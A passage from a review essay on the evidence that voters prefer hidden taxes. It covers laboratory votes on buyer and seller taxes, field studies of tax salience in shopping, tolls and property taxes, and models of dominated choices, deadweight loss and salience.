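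Oprea (2025) answers in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* that the comprehension questions were meant to train people, and that their errors fell sharply as they were corrected. He also objects to using medians. Among people who made no training errors, the *mean* value of every mirror still differed from the correct value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and about 75% of all deviations were in that direction. The link between people's errors on lotteries and on mirrors also remained. Simonsohn (2025) defended the median in *“Complexity” 2*, and Oprea responded in *Reply to Data Colada [125]* that it hides this asymmetry.

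Both can be right about the numbers. If more than half of careful participants value a mirror correctly and most of the others err in one direction, the median is correct but the mean is skewed. The median better describes the typical careful person, while the mean reflects the systematic errors that a minority still makes. In *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, Oprea denies that he wants to replace prospect theory with complexity and says his argument is about what the theory describes.

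More recent evidence favours the critics on the larger question. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with more than 4,000 people. The researchers either stressed that the riskless tasks involved no risk or looked only at tasks that people had understood. Either way, people remained averse to small risks in the risky tasks, and still changed their preferences when both probabilities were scaled down. In the riskless tasks, both patterns became much weaker. This suggests that confusion caused much of the similarity between lotteries and mirrors, and that most people respond to risk itself.

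Careless answers are also less of a problem for simple choices than for prices. Choosing at random between two options pulls the result towards 50%, so carelessness can't explain why 92% of Kahneman and Tversky's participants gambled on an 80% chance of losing 4,000. However, experiments that use choices to compare lotteries with mirrors have produced conflicting results. Oprea cites one by Ferdinand Vieider in which people treated the two almost identically, while Simonsohn describes one by George Wu that found large differences.

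### Asking about taxes

Tax researchers must decide whether to ask people to rate each tax separately or choose between them. Slovic and colleagues argue that these tasks lead to different kinds of thinking and often to inconsistent results. When people judge one thing at a time, they tend to start from a convenient number and adjust it, whereas when they choose, they look for a reason that justifies their choice.

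People might show a stronger preference for hidden taxes when they choose between taxes than when they rate each one separately. Someone choosing between a business tax and an income tax can easily justify the business tax by saying "The business pays, not me." That reason may matter less to someone rating a business tax on its own. McCaffery and Baron measured choices in the insurance experiment but used rating scales to compare taxes with direct payments. The sizes of those effects aren't comparable, and a weak result in one format is not good evidence against a strong result in the other.

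McCaffery and Baron showed the same participants both versions of a question, which could have biased the results in either direction. Someone who notices that two questions are equivalent may repeat her earlier answer to seem consistent, which would hide a contradiction. But someone who answers a question and then sees it again with a prompt about who bears the tax may guess that the researcher expects her to change her mind.

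Showing each version to different people avoids both problems but creates another, because people can use a rating scale differently depending on what comparisons they have in mind. Michael Birnbaum demonstrated this in 1999 by asking one group to rate how large the number 9 was and another to rate 221. On average, 9 got the higher rating. Similarly, people who see only a business tax or only an income tax might compare it with other taxes of the same kind.

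Experiments on risk suggest that seeing both versions of a question doesn't usually create an effect by itself. Sprenger found a difference between certainty and probability equivalents both within and between subjects, and Oprea got almost the same results when he used only the version each person saw first. These experiments measured prices and choices, however, not ratings of policies. A tax study could easily check whether the same is true of policy ratings by randomising the order of the versions and analysing everyone's first answer separately.

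### Which hidden-tax findings are most exposed

The finding that people like a tax more when it is uncertain who will pay is probably the most sensitive to how the question is asked, because attitudes to uncertain losses change with the wording, the method and what people take as given. The effect might shrink or reverse if the income tax were already in place, or if people named an acceptable chance of paying instead of choosing a tax.

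The general preference for hidden taxes is somewhat less likely to depend on how the question is asked. Someone who thinks only about who hands over the money isn't considering a gamble, so the way a researcher measures attitudes to risk shouldn't much affect her answer. Her answer could still depend on whether she rates the taxes or chooses between them, and on whether the income tax is new. The slight effect of prompts in the insurance experiment is harder to interpret, because participants' attempts to look consistent could have hidden part of it.

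The split-tax experiments are the least vulnerable to the objection that answers depend on how the question is asked, because that dependence is their finding. McCaffery and Baron found that people wanted a higher total tax when they set only one of its two parts.

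## Does the preference survive votes, real money and experience?

McCaffery and Baron's participants received the same fee whichever tax they preferred. In *Testing the Mill hypothesis of fiscal illusion* (2004; final version 2005), Sausgruber and Tyran tested Mill's claim that people notice direct taxes more than indirect ones, using an experiment in which mistakes cost participants money. Students earned money by trading and then voted on a tax that would reduce their earnings.

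### A vote on taxing trades

Eighty students at the University of Innsbruck traded in 20 small markets, each with four students as buyers and two computerised sellers. In every trading period, a buyer could purchase up to two units of a good, each worth 140 points to her. The price was usually between 100 and 105 points, so she earned 70 to 80 points a period. After 15 periods, the buyers voted on a proposal to tax each sale by 25 points and divide the revenue equally among the buyers and sellers. It passed if at least two of the four buyers supported it.

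In half of the markets buyers would owe the tax (the direct version), and in the other half sellers would owe it (the indirect version). Sausgruber and Tyran chose the values and costs so that buyers would bear the whole tax in both versions:

| Points per buyer per period | Buyers owe the tax | Sellers owe the tax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tax she hands over on two units | 50 | 0 |
| Extra she pays through a higher price | 0 | 50 |
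| Her share of the revenue | 33 | 33 |
| Net loss | 17 | 17 |

The two sellers received a third of the revenue, so buyers got back less than they lost. A buyer who cared only about her earnings should have voted no in both versions, and she had enough information to work this out. Fairness to the sellers was hardly a consideration, since they were computer programs. The markets also behaved as planned. When a proposal passed, buyers lost an average of 16.8 points a period, with no significant difference between the versions.

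In the first vote, the proposal passed in nine of the ten markets with an indirect tax and failed in nine of the ten with a direct tax. The individual votes were less lopsided, with 63% of buyers supporting the indirect version and 28% the direct one. The voting rule magnified the difference. Only 11 of the 40 buyers voted for the direct tax, and it passed in one market, so at least seven of the nine rejections must have been one vote short. The gap between 63% and 28% is therefore a better guide than the market results to how strongly people reacted.

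Buyers forecast prices with and without the tax before they learned the result, and earned a bonus for accuracy. Sausgruber and Tyran used the forecasts to calculate how much each buyer expected to gain or lose. With the direct tax, the average buyer expected to lose 9.9 points a period. With the indirect tax, she expected to gain 10.3 points, mostly because she underestimated the price rise. About 30% of buyers facing the indirect tax expected no price rise, and roughly another 40% expected one that was too small.

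This fits the narrower version of the isolation view, in which people adjust for what is hidden, but not by enough. There is little need to assume that buyers like to gamble, because 55% of them expected to gain from the indirect tax, close to the 63% who voted for it.

The procedure may have made the error somewhat larger. Before voting, buyers had to work out how much tax they would hand over and how much revenue they would receive. In the indirect version they would hand over nothing, so these questions drew attention to the benefit but not the cost. The stakes were also low, since passing the tax cost a buyer about €1.25 over the next 15 periods. Because nobody chose between two taxes, the experiment shows that people accept a programme more readily when its tax is hidden, which is close to, but not the same as, preferring the hidden tax.

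### Voting again

Each group voted three times and traded for 15 periods after every vote. The second vote was on the same version of the tax as the first, and the third was on the other version:

| | Indirect tax: passed | Indirect tax: expected change in earnings | Direct tax: passed | Direct tax: expected change in earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First vote | 9 of 10 | +10.3 | 1 of 10 | −9.9 |
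| Second vote | 5 of 10 | −2.1 | 2 of 10 | −20.5 |
| Third vote, after two on the other version | 3 of 10 | −4.2 | 2 of 10 | −19.8 |

By the second vote, the difference in outcomes was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16), but ten markets per version are too few to conclude that it had disappeared. If the true rates were 50% and 20%, an experiment of this size would produce a significant difference only about one time in four. Buyers' forecasts still differed clearly between versions. Those voting on the indirect tax now expected a small loss, but the true loss was about 17 points.

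The third vote suggests that people can learn without experiencing the tax. Of the ten groups that started with the direct version, most had rejected it twice and so had never traded under any tax. Yet only three of the ten passed the indirect version, compared with nine of the ten groups that voted on it with no experience. Working out twice why the direct version was a bad deal may have helped them see that the indirect one was too.

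Sausgruber and Tyran warn that their setting made learning easy. The market was simple and stable, and before each vote buyers could look up prices and their own earnings from the previous 15 periods.

### Paying extra to tax the other side

In a later study, *Are We Taxing Ourselves?*, Sausgruber and Tyran (2010) asked people to choose between two taxes. Groups of five buyers again traded with computerised sellers, but this time nobody got any of the revenue back. Either buyers would owe a tax of 25 points on each unit, or sellers would owe a higher one. Each buyer named the highest seller tax she would accept to avoid the buyer tax, and the middle answer became the group's limit. The computer then drew a number between 25 and 50. If the number was below the limit, sellers owed a tax of that size. Otherwise buyers owed 25. The limit affected only whether the seller tax applied, not how high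 it was, so buyers had no reason to misstate the highest tax they would accept.

In this market, a seller tax above 25 left buyers worse off than a buyer tax of 25, so choosing the seller tax was a dominated choice for a buyer. A comparison between two equally large taxes cannot reveal such a choice. Buyers could not calculate the price rise because they did not know the sellers' costs, but they only needed to see that a higher tax would cost them more, whoever owed it.

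In the first vote, 57% of 75 buyers accepted a seller tax above 25. Some may have been confused or careless, so Sausgruber and Tyran also ran a version with the taxes swapped, in which 24% of 70 buyers accepted a higher *buyer* tax to avoid a seller tax of 25. The difference suggests that about a third of inexperienced voters were willing to pay more to put the tax on someone else.

The groups' limits averaged 31.5 points, against 25.1 when the taxes were swapped. The difference is about a quarter of the original tax, as if households would accept a business tax of $1,250 to avoid an income tax of $1,000. Groups that ended up with the higher seller tax earned about 20% less than the others, though only three groups had that tax in the first round.

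This is probably the best evidence that the preference for hidden taxes holds when real money is at stake, but it doesn't show which explanation is right. A buyer may have forgotten about the tax's effect on prices, or she may have thought that sellers might absorb the tax and preferred that chance to a bill she was certain to pay.

### Discussion and evidence

Discussing the seller tax before voting did not make groups less likely to accept it, though discussion should help if people choose the wrong tax because they overlook something. Sausgruber and Tyran let 12 other groups exchange written messages for five minutes before each vote. In the first round, every group received at least one message with a correct argument, but eight of the 12 accepted a seller tax above 25, the same proportion as without discussion.

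People did listen to each other, but they heard more bad arguments than good ones (33% of relevant messages against 22%, not a significant difference). Among those who changed their position during the discussion, 18 of 20 accepted the higher tax when nobody in their group argued consistently for the right answer, compared with six of 13 when somebody did. Positions became more alike within groups and more different between them.

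Experience worked better, though slowly. Over five votes, the share of buyers who accepted a seller tax above 25 fell from 57% to 40% without discussion and from 65% to 42% with it. Progress was slow partly because a group could vote for a costly tax and then escape it through the computer's draw. When a group did have to trade under a tax it had wrongly accepted, its limit fell in the next vote in 31 of 33 cases. Some of these limits would probably have fallen anyway, because unusually high limits tend to move back towards the average.

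Discussion also became more useful once people had seen the results. In groups that traded under the higher tax, the share of correct messages rose by 21 percentage points between the first and second votes, while in other groups it fell by 18. An earlier version of the study, *Tax Salience, Voting, and Deliberation* (2008), concludes that voters are less biased if they can discuss their experience of the taxes.

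To test whether seeing results would change people's minds, Sausgruber and Tyran showed 40 new participants the prices and earnings that had followed nine earlier votes. Another 40 did not see this information. Nobody traded between the first and second votes, so neither group could learn from its own experience. In the second vote, 80% of the informed participants chose the cheaper tax, while the others barely improved. The researchers estimated that the information removed about four-fifths of the bias.

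McCaffery and Baron's prompts had much less effect, perhaps because they asked people to reason about who ultimately bears a tax. The Innsbruck participants saw how much people had earned under each tax, so they could compare the totals without working out why one was lower.

### Shoppers who forget the tax

Most of the evidence from outside the laboratory is about whether people underreact to hidden taxes, not whether they prefer them, but it can show whether people learn to notice a tax they pay repeatedly.

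*Salience and Taxation* reports a three-week experiment in a grocery store, where researchers added tags to about 750 cosmetics, deodorants and hair accessories showing their prices with the 7.375% sales tax included. Sales fell by about 8% compared with similar products and nearby stores. Given how strongly shoppers normally reacted to prices, this implies that a 10% tax added at the till reduced sales only as much as a 3.5% price rise.

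The hundreds of new tags could have put shoppers off for other reasons. The effect was also less certain than the usual tests suggest. When the economists compared it with the changes they would have found for other products, stores and weeks, the p-values were 0.07 for quantity and 0.04 for revenue.

Their evidence on beer covers a much longer period, 1970 to 2003. When an American state's excise tax raised the price of beer by 1%, people drank about 0.9% less. A sales tax increase of the same size reduced consumption by only about 0.2%. The gap is partly because a sales tax also raises the prices of many other goods, but adjusting for this brings the sales tax figure only to about 0.3%. The gap was still there three years after a tax change. Beer drinkers pay sales tax often, so repetition alone doesn't seem to teach people to take a tax into account.

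People may be more attentive to larger taxes. *Attention Variation and Welfare* (Taubinsky and Rees-Jones, 2018) reports an online shopping experiment in which about 3,000 people reacted to ordinary sales taxes as if they were a quarter of their real size. When the tax rates were tripled, attention nearly doubled. A 7% tax would feel like a price rise of about 2%, and a 21% tax like one of about 10%. The decisions were brief and involved household products, and an unusually high rate may attract attention partly because it is unfamiliar. This finding is again about underreaction, but it suggests that people would overlook a smaller share of a large hidden tax than of a small one.

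Fochmann and Weimann (2011), in *The Effects of Tax Salience and Tax Experience on Individual Work Efforts*, found that people underreacted to an income tax. They paid 245 employed people in Germany to fold letters. Everyone in the main comparison kept 9 cents per letter, but some earned 9 cents tax-free, some earned 12 cents and paid 25% tax, and some earned 18 cents and paid 50%. Those who paid tax worked harder, as though they had noticed the higher wage more than the tax. Alternatively, 18 cents may have seemed generous, and people may have wanted to work harder in return. Fochmann and Weimann also report that people's perception of a tax depends on their experience of being taxed.

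People seem to underreact to taxes left out of advertised prices even when a purchase, such as an airline ticket, costs hundreds of dollars. In January 2012, the US government began requiring airlines and travel websites to include taxes in the fares they advertised. In *Hidden Baggage*, Bradley and Feldman used this change to compare more and less heavily taxed routes. After the change, passengers bore less of the tax and bought fewer tickets on the heavily taxed routes. The main weakness is that the rule took effect everywhere at once, and heavily taxed routes may have changed for other reasons at about the same time. In *Raising the Stakes*, Feldman, Goldin and Homonoff cite further evidence that visibility matters for taxes on cigarettes, soft drinks and hybrid cars.

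### Tolls and property taxes

How governments set taxes bears more directly on what voters prefer. Finkelstein's *E-ZTAX* covers the toll histories of 123 American roads, bridges and tunnels, 87 of which had introduced electronic payment by 2005. In a Massachusetts survey, 85% of drivers who paid electronically misjudged the toll they had just paid, compared with 31% of those who paid cash.

Operators raised tolls more often after electronic payment arrived. Finkelstein (2009) estimates that once about 60% of payments are electronic, tolls are 20–40% higher than they would have been with cash alone. In the same year, Galle called the evidence for such an effect unconvincing.

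Finkelstein found two possible reasons for the increase. Drivers became less responsive to tolls, a form of underreaction that makes a higher toll more profitable. Elections also seemed to matter less. With cash tolls, increases were about 75% smaller in election years than in other years, but with electronic tolls there was no sign of this difference. The change was clearest in years when only the state legislature was up for election. Politicians may therefore have expected fewer complaints. This suggests that voters were less opposed to the increases, but not that they would have chosen the electronic toll because it was hidden, since it is also convenient.

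When drivers who paid electronically guessed the toll wrong, they usually guessed too high, by $1.33 on average in Massachusetts, where the average toll was about $1.15. So if they objected less to increases, it was probably because they didn't feel themselves paying, not because they thought the toll was lower than it was. Finkelstein found no clear evidence that regular bills corrected this. She compared operators that sent drivers monthly statements automatically with those that did not, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fairly large difference.

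The main concern is that operators did not adopt electronic payment at random and may have done so when they were already planning to raise tolls, for example to pay for repairs. But Finkelstein found no unusual change in tolls, traffic or revenue before adoption, and her result did not change when she accounted for infrastructure projects.

Property taxes provide similar evidence. Many American homeowners pay theirs through their lender, as part of a monthly mortgage payment. Others get a large bill from the local government. Cabral and Hoxby (2012), in *The Hated Property Tax*, found that property taxes were higher, and tax revolts less likely, in areas where more people paid through their lenders. This is evidence about political resistance rather than a direct choice between taxes. Places with many mortgages also differ from other places in ways that affect local taxes, so the finding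 depends on how well the study adjusted for those differences.

### Carbon taxes and efficiency standards

Climate policy gives voters something closer to a choice between a visible cost and a hidden one. A carbon tax visibly raises the price of fuel. A fuel-efficiency standard forces manufacturers to build more efficient cars, and buyers pay for this in the price of the car, which doesn't show the cost separately.

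*Exploring Citizen Support for Different Types of Climate Policy* (Rhodes, Axsen and Jaccard, 2017) surveyed 1,306 Canadians and found more opposition to carbon taxes than to other types of policy, including regulations such as efficiency standards. A preference for hidden costs would produce this result. But the survey did not offer people a tax and a standard with the same cost and effect on emissions. People could also prefer a standard because they think it is more certain to work, or because they don't trust the government with the tax revenue.

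Votes in Washington State show how hard it is to isolate the effect of visibility. In 2016, 59% of voters rejected a carbon tax, even though it came with cuts to other taxes. In 2024, 62% voted to keep a system that makes large polluters buy permits, which raises fuel prices for drivers. On their own, these results look like strong evidence that people prefer hidden taxes.

But in 2018, 57% of the state's voters had rejected a carbon fee on large polluters, so charging companies was not enough to win the vote. By 2024 the cost of the permits was not well hidden, because the campaign to abolish them constantly talked about petrol prices. Voters may have kept the system because it already existed and was paying for things they wanted. The Washington votes are weak evidence for the preference, and the Canadian survey is only somewhat stronger.

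### The feedback that voters get

The Innsbruck experiments are the only studies here in which people voted on taxes that affected their own earnings. They suggest that a substantial minority of inexperienced voters will pay more to have someone else owe a tax. The size of that minority among real taxpayers is less certain.

The 80 people in the information experiment also answered hypothetical questions about taxes on beer, electricity and insurance. They chose the tax on sellers in 79% of answers when it was the lower of the two options, and the tax on buyers in 70% when that was lower. This nine-point difference is in the expected direction but much smaller than the 33-point difference in the laboratory votes. Perhaps people are less biased about familiar products, or the hypothetical questions were easier because they only asked people to choose between two stated taxes. Participants'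 answers about real products were only weakly related to their votes in the laboratory (a correlation of 0.09).

None of these experiments varied whether people could know who would bear the tax, so they do not test McCaffery and Baron's finding that uncertainty about who pays makes a hidden tax *more* attractive.

The bias faded most when people saw what they, or others like them, had earned under each tax. Real taxpayers almost never see this. When a business tax rises, wages and prices also change for many other reasons, and nobody can look up what a loaf of bread would have cost without the tax. The two taxes are rarely in force in comparable places at the same time, and years may pass before voters face a similar choice. Voters do hear plenty of discussion, but in Innsbruck discussion alone did not reduce the bias.

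Repeated payment is not a good substitute, as the beer drinkers show. So the preference will probably last longer among real voters than it did in the laboratory, unless someone gives them a credible estimate of what each tax would cost a household like theirs.

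## Is the preference a mistake, and what does it cost?

Under expected utility theory, a household that prefers an uncertain business tax makes a mistake only if describing the same taxes differently changes its preference, or if it chooses an option that leaves it poorer than another would, whatever happens.

McCaffery and Baron looked for changes of mind and found many. But when a person's answers contradict each other, we know only that at least one differs from what she really wants, not which one. In the split-tax experiment, people chose a lower total tax when they set it directly than when they set only one of the two taxes. The lower figure may be closer to what they wanted, since they had the whole tax in view, but the experiment can't prove this. A dominated choice is better evidence of a mistake, because it is worse for anyone who prefers more money to less.

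### Two reasonable choices that add up badly

The standard example is the pair of decisions, mentioned earlier, from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Most people took a sure gain of $240 and accepted a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Together, these choices left them $10 worse off than the two options they rejected would have, whether they won or lost the gamble. Another group chose similarly in a modified version played for real money.

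A government could present a household with a similar pair. Suppose the household finds a sure $900 as good as an even chance of receiving $2,000, and a sure tax of $890 as bad as an even chance of paying $2,000. It then has to choose a benefit and a tax:

| | Household's choice | Option it turns down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit | $910 for certain | 50% chance of $2,000 |
| Tax | 50% chance of paying $2,000 | $900 for certain |
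| Better overall result (50%) | +$910 | +$1,100 |
| Worse overall result (50%) | −$1,090 | −$900 |

The household ends up $190 worse off in both rows.

Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, prove that this can happen to almost anyone who makes each decision separately. In the example, the benefit gamble is the tax gamble with $2,000 added to both outcomes. The household would give up $100 on average to avoid the benefit gamble, but it would give up $110 on average to keep the tax gamble. When a person's willingness to pay for certainty changes like this, someone can choose two sure amounts to offer her so that she takes the more expensive one and refuses the cheaper one. The only exceptions are people whose attitude to a gamble stays the same when a fixed sum is added to every outcome, which economists call constant absolute risk aversion.

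The proof shows only that a dominated choice is possible, and the loss may be small. The household with logarithmic utility in the first example could also make such a choice, but with gambles of this size it would lose at most about 40 cents. Rabin and Weizsäcker calculate that a person with the average preferences in their survey could lose about $183 on a single pair of choices. They also prove that even a slight tendency to judge decisions separately makes dominated choices possible, so people who partly allow for a second tax, as McCaffery and Baron's participants did, are still at risk.

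To see how often people make this mistake, they repeated the 1981 problem with 190 people in London and a representative sample of Americans:

| Participants and stakes | Chose the dominated pair when deciding separately | Chose it when they saw the combined results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| London, real money, up to £10 | 28% | 0% |
| London, hypothetical, up to £10 | 34% | – |
| London, hypothetical, up to £1,000 | 54% | – |
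| United States, hypothetical, up to $1,000 | 66% | 6% |

Using real money made no significant difference to how often people made the mistake, but larger hypothetical stakes made it more common. Better-educated people were no less likely to make it. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate that about 89% of people judged the decisions separately, though their estimate assumes that everyone has the same preferences. Judging decisions separately doesn't explain every mistake, because in another of their problems 29% chose the dominated pair even when they saw the combined results. They have no good explanation for this.

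They consider these choices errors under any preferences that economists have seriously proposed. One possible defence is that people care about good and bad news as it arrives, so judging each gamble by itself can make sense. That defence fails when both gambles end at the same moment, as they did here, but it is more plausible for taxes whose costs become clear years apart.

### Do hidden-tax studies show dominated choices?

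McCaffery and Baron's studies show that people's preferences are inconsistent, but not that people choose options certain to leave them worse off, because the studies never offered a hidden tax that was certain to cost them more. The clearest evidence of such choices comes from Sausgruber and Tyran's experimental votes in Innsbruck, where about a third of inexperienced buyers seem to have accepted a higher tax on sellers to avoid a lower one on themselves.

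Some people who preferred a hidden tax may have chosen sensibly given a false belief, for example that sellers would absorb the tax. That would still be a mistake about how markets work, but a voter who learns the facts can correct it without changing what she wants.

Many households really would pay less under a business tax than under an income tax, whereas every buyer in the Innsbruck experiment lost from the seller tax. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a third of real voters who prefer a business tax are making the same mistake. It also involved only one decision at a time. No study has tested whether voters choose several taxes that each look attractive but are jointly dominated, although Rabin and Weizsäcker's results suggest that they might.

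### What a worse tax costs

The deadweight loss from a tax on a product comes from the purchases that people give up when the price rises.

Suppose a household buys 680 units a year of each of two goods, at $10 a unit. It buys 80 fewer units of a good for each dollar added to the price, and sellers pass on taxes in full. The government wants $1,200 from the household:

| | $1.00 a unit on both goods, labelled as a tax | $2.50 a unit on the maker of one good |
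| --- | --- | --- |
| Units bought of each taxed good | 600 | 480 |
| Revenue | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Deadweight loss | $80 | $250 |
| Household's total loss | $1,280 | $1,450 |

Under the $2.50 tax, the household gives up 200 units. The first was worth barely more than its $10 price, and the last was worth almost $12.50. The household therefore loses an average of $1.25 a unit, or $250 in total. Under the $1.00 tax, it gives up 80 units of each good and loses an average of 50 cents a unit. Doubling a tax doubles both the number of units lost and the average loss on each, so the deadweight loss quadruples.

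The maker's tax costs $170 more because it falls on only one good, not because it is hidden. A hidden tax of $1.00 on both goods would cost the same as the open one. A preference for hidden taxes therefore wastes money only when it leads voters to accept a worse-designed tax.

McCaffery and Baron worry that a voter who thinks the maker will pay feels better about the $2.50 tax when she votes, but then has less money to live on. They compare this to Daniel Kahneman's distinction between the utility that guides a decision and the utility a person later experiences.

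McCaffery and Baron expect such mistakes to last longer in politics than in markets. A company can profit by offering customers a cheaper product, but a politician who explains the cost of a hidden tax can't keep the savings and may just look like someone who wants to raise taxes. They also expect hidden taxes to add to open ones more than replace them, because politicians spend the new money on popular programmes, which then become hard to cut. They suspect that the payroll tax and Social Security grew partly in this way.

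This is an argument about what could happen, without an estimate of the cost. The two researchers also point out that the corporate income tax, despite its appeal, raised less than 10% of US federal revenue when they wrote in 2006. They think competition between governments keeps the tax low, which would also limit the damage. Galle suggests in *Hidden Taxes* that hiding a tax might even reduce taxation, because voters who notice the tax know that others don't, so they can't rely on other people to lobby against it.

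Galle also considers whether people in the split-tax experiments might have had a good reason to prefer two small taxes to one large one. Several small taxes can do less harm, as in the table, but he sees little sign that participants had this in mind. This reasoning would not have justified their answers anyway, because splitting a tax reduces the deadweight loss only if the parts fall on different things, and both of their taxes fell on the same salaries.

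### The case for taxes that people don't notice

Some ways of hiding a tax reduce the deadweight loss. Suppose the government adds a tax on one of the goods at the till, and shoppers react to only a quarter of it. A tax of about $1.87 a unit would raise the same $1,200. The household would buy only 37 fewer units, and the deadweight loss would be about $9.

Shoppers still have to find the money they didn't plan to spend. Galle notes that this matters little if they go without a pack of gum, but a lot if they can't pay the rent. The $9 figure doesn't include this harm.

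The maker's tax has no such advantage. Voters may not know about it, but shoppers see the full $12.50 on the shelf and buy less. In Gamage and Shanske's terms, its political salience is low but its market salience is high. They think many ways of reducing one kind of salience will increase the other. A tax added at the till might be an example, if shoppers forget it while choosing but see the word "tax" on every receipt.

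Gamage and Shanske argue that governments should generally make taxes less noticeable in markets. One objection is that people would then respond too little to taxes meant to change their behaviour, such as a tax on pollution. They reply that the government could raise the rate until the tax deterred as much pollution as before.

Gamage and Shanske also reject the common view that it is wrong to make taxes less noticeable to voters. People judge what a tax costs them against their pre-tax income, but that income depends on having a government, and nobody knows what they would earn without one. Gamage and Shanske therefore think that drawing more attention to a tax gives voters an arbitrary figure, and that democratic values don't determine how noticeable the tax should be.

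This is a reasonable objection to telling voters that taxes "take" a certain share of what they earn. It is much weaker when voters are choosing between two taxes that pay for the same thing. The household in the example loses $170 more under one tax than the other. Calculating that difference doesn't require knowing what the household would earn if there were no government.

Even the efficiency gain from unnoticed taxes may be limited. If people ignore a tax because working it out isn't worth the effort, they should start paying attention when it gets large, and Galle concludes that hidden taxes then couldn't raise very much. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones did find that attention rose with the tax rate, but Feldman and colleagues found no evidence of this in a laboratory shopping experiment with real stakes.

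The reason people overlook a tax also affects who pays it. According to *Hidden Taxes*, poorer people probably bear more of the burden if people overlook the tax because of a cognitive limitation, and richer people do if people choose to ignore it. In the second case, richer people would be expected to bear more because a few dollars matter more to poorer people, so poorer people have more reason to look out for the tax.

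### Equality, efficiency and honesty

In *Tax Salience*, Craig and Sher (2026) model a government that taxes everyone's income at one rate and shares the revenue equally. People decide how much to work based on the tax rate they perceive, which may be lower than the true rate.

Suppose everyone would earn $100,000 without a tax and $1,000 less for each percentage point of tax they perceive. (This is a stronger reaction than one would expect in reality, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) At a rate of 40%, each person earns $60,000. If they think the rate is 35%, they earn $65,000. Each person then works a little more than she would if she knew the true rate, which leaves her worse off by the equivalent of $125 after she pays an extra $2,000 in tax. But everyone else pays the extra tax too, so she gets $2,000 back and is better off by $1,875 overall.

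When incomes differ, hiding more of the tax can hurt high earners. Once people perceive only three-quarters of the tax, hiding more of it makes anyone who earns more than four times the average worse off. But Craig and Sher prove that equality always increases, and that total utility still rises if the government sets the best tax rate for each level of salience. Redistribution does less damage when people react less to taxes, so the government redistributes more. Efficiency could rise or fall, because the harm from the higher tax rate may outweigh the benefit of weaker reactions.

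Craig and Sher treat honesty as a separate goal, which a government sacrifices when it hides a tax. Some people think a government should never deliberately mislead its citizens, even if they all end up richer. Others may object because citizens who discover the deception could lose trust in the government, which would do harm of its own. Craig and Sher say that governments can't maximise both welfare and honesty, but not how to weigh one against the other.

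Craig and Sher's results depend on people misjudging what they take home from extra work. If a business tax lowers wages, a worker sees her lower wage and decides how much to work based on it, whether or not she knows a tax caused it. Hiding that tax from her as a voter therefore doesn't produce the gain in their model, and they explicitly leave such cases out.
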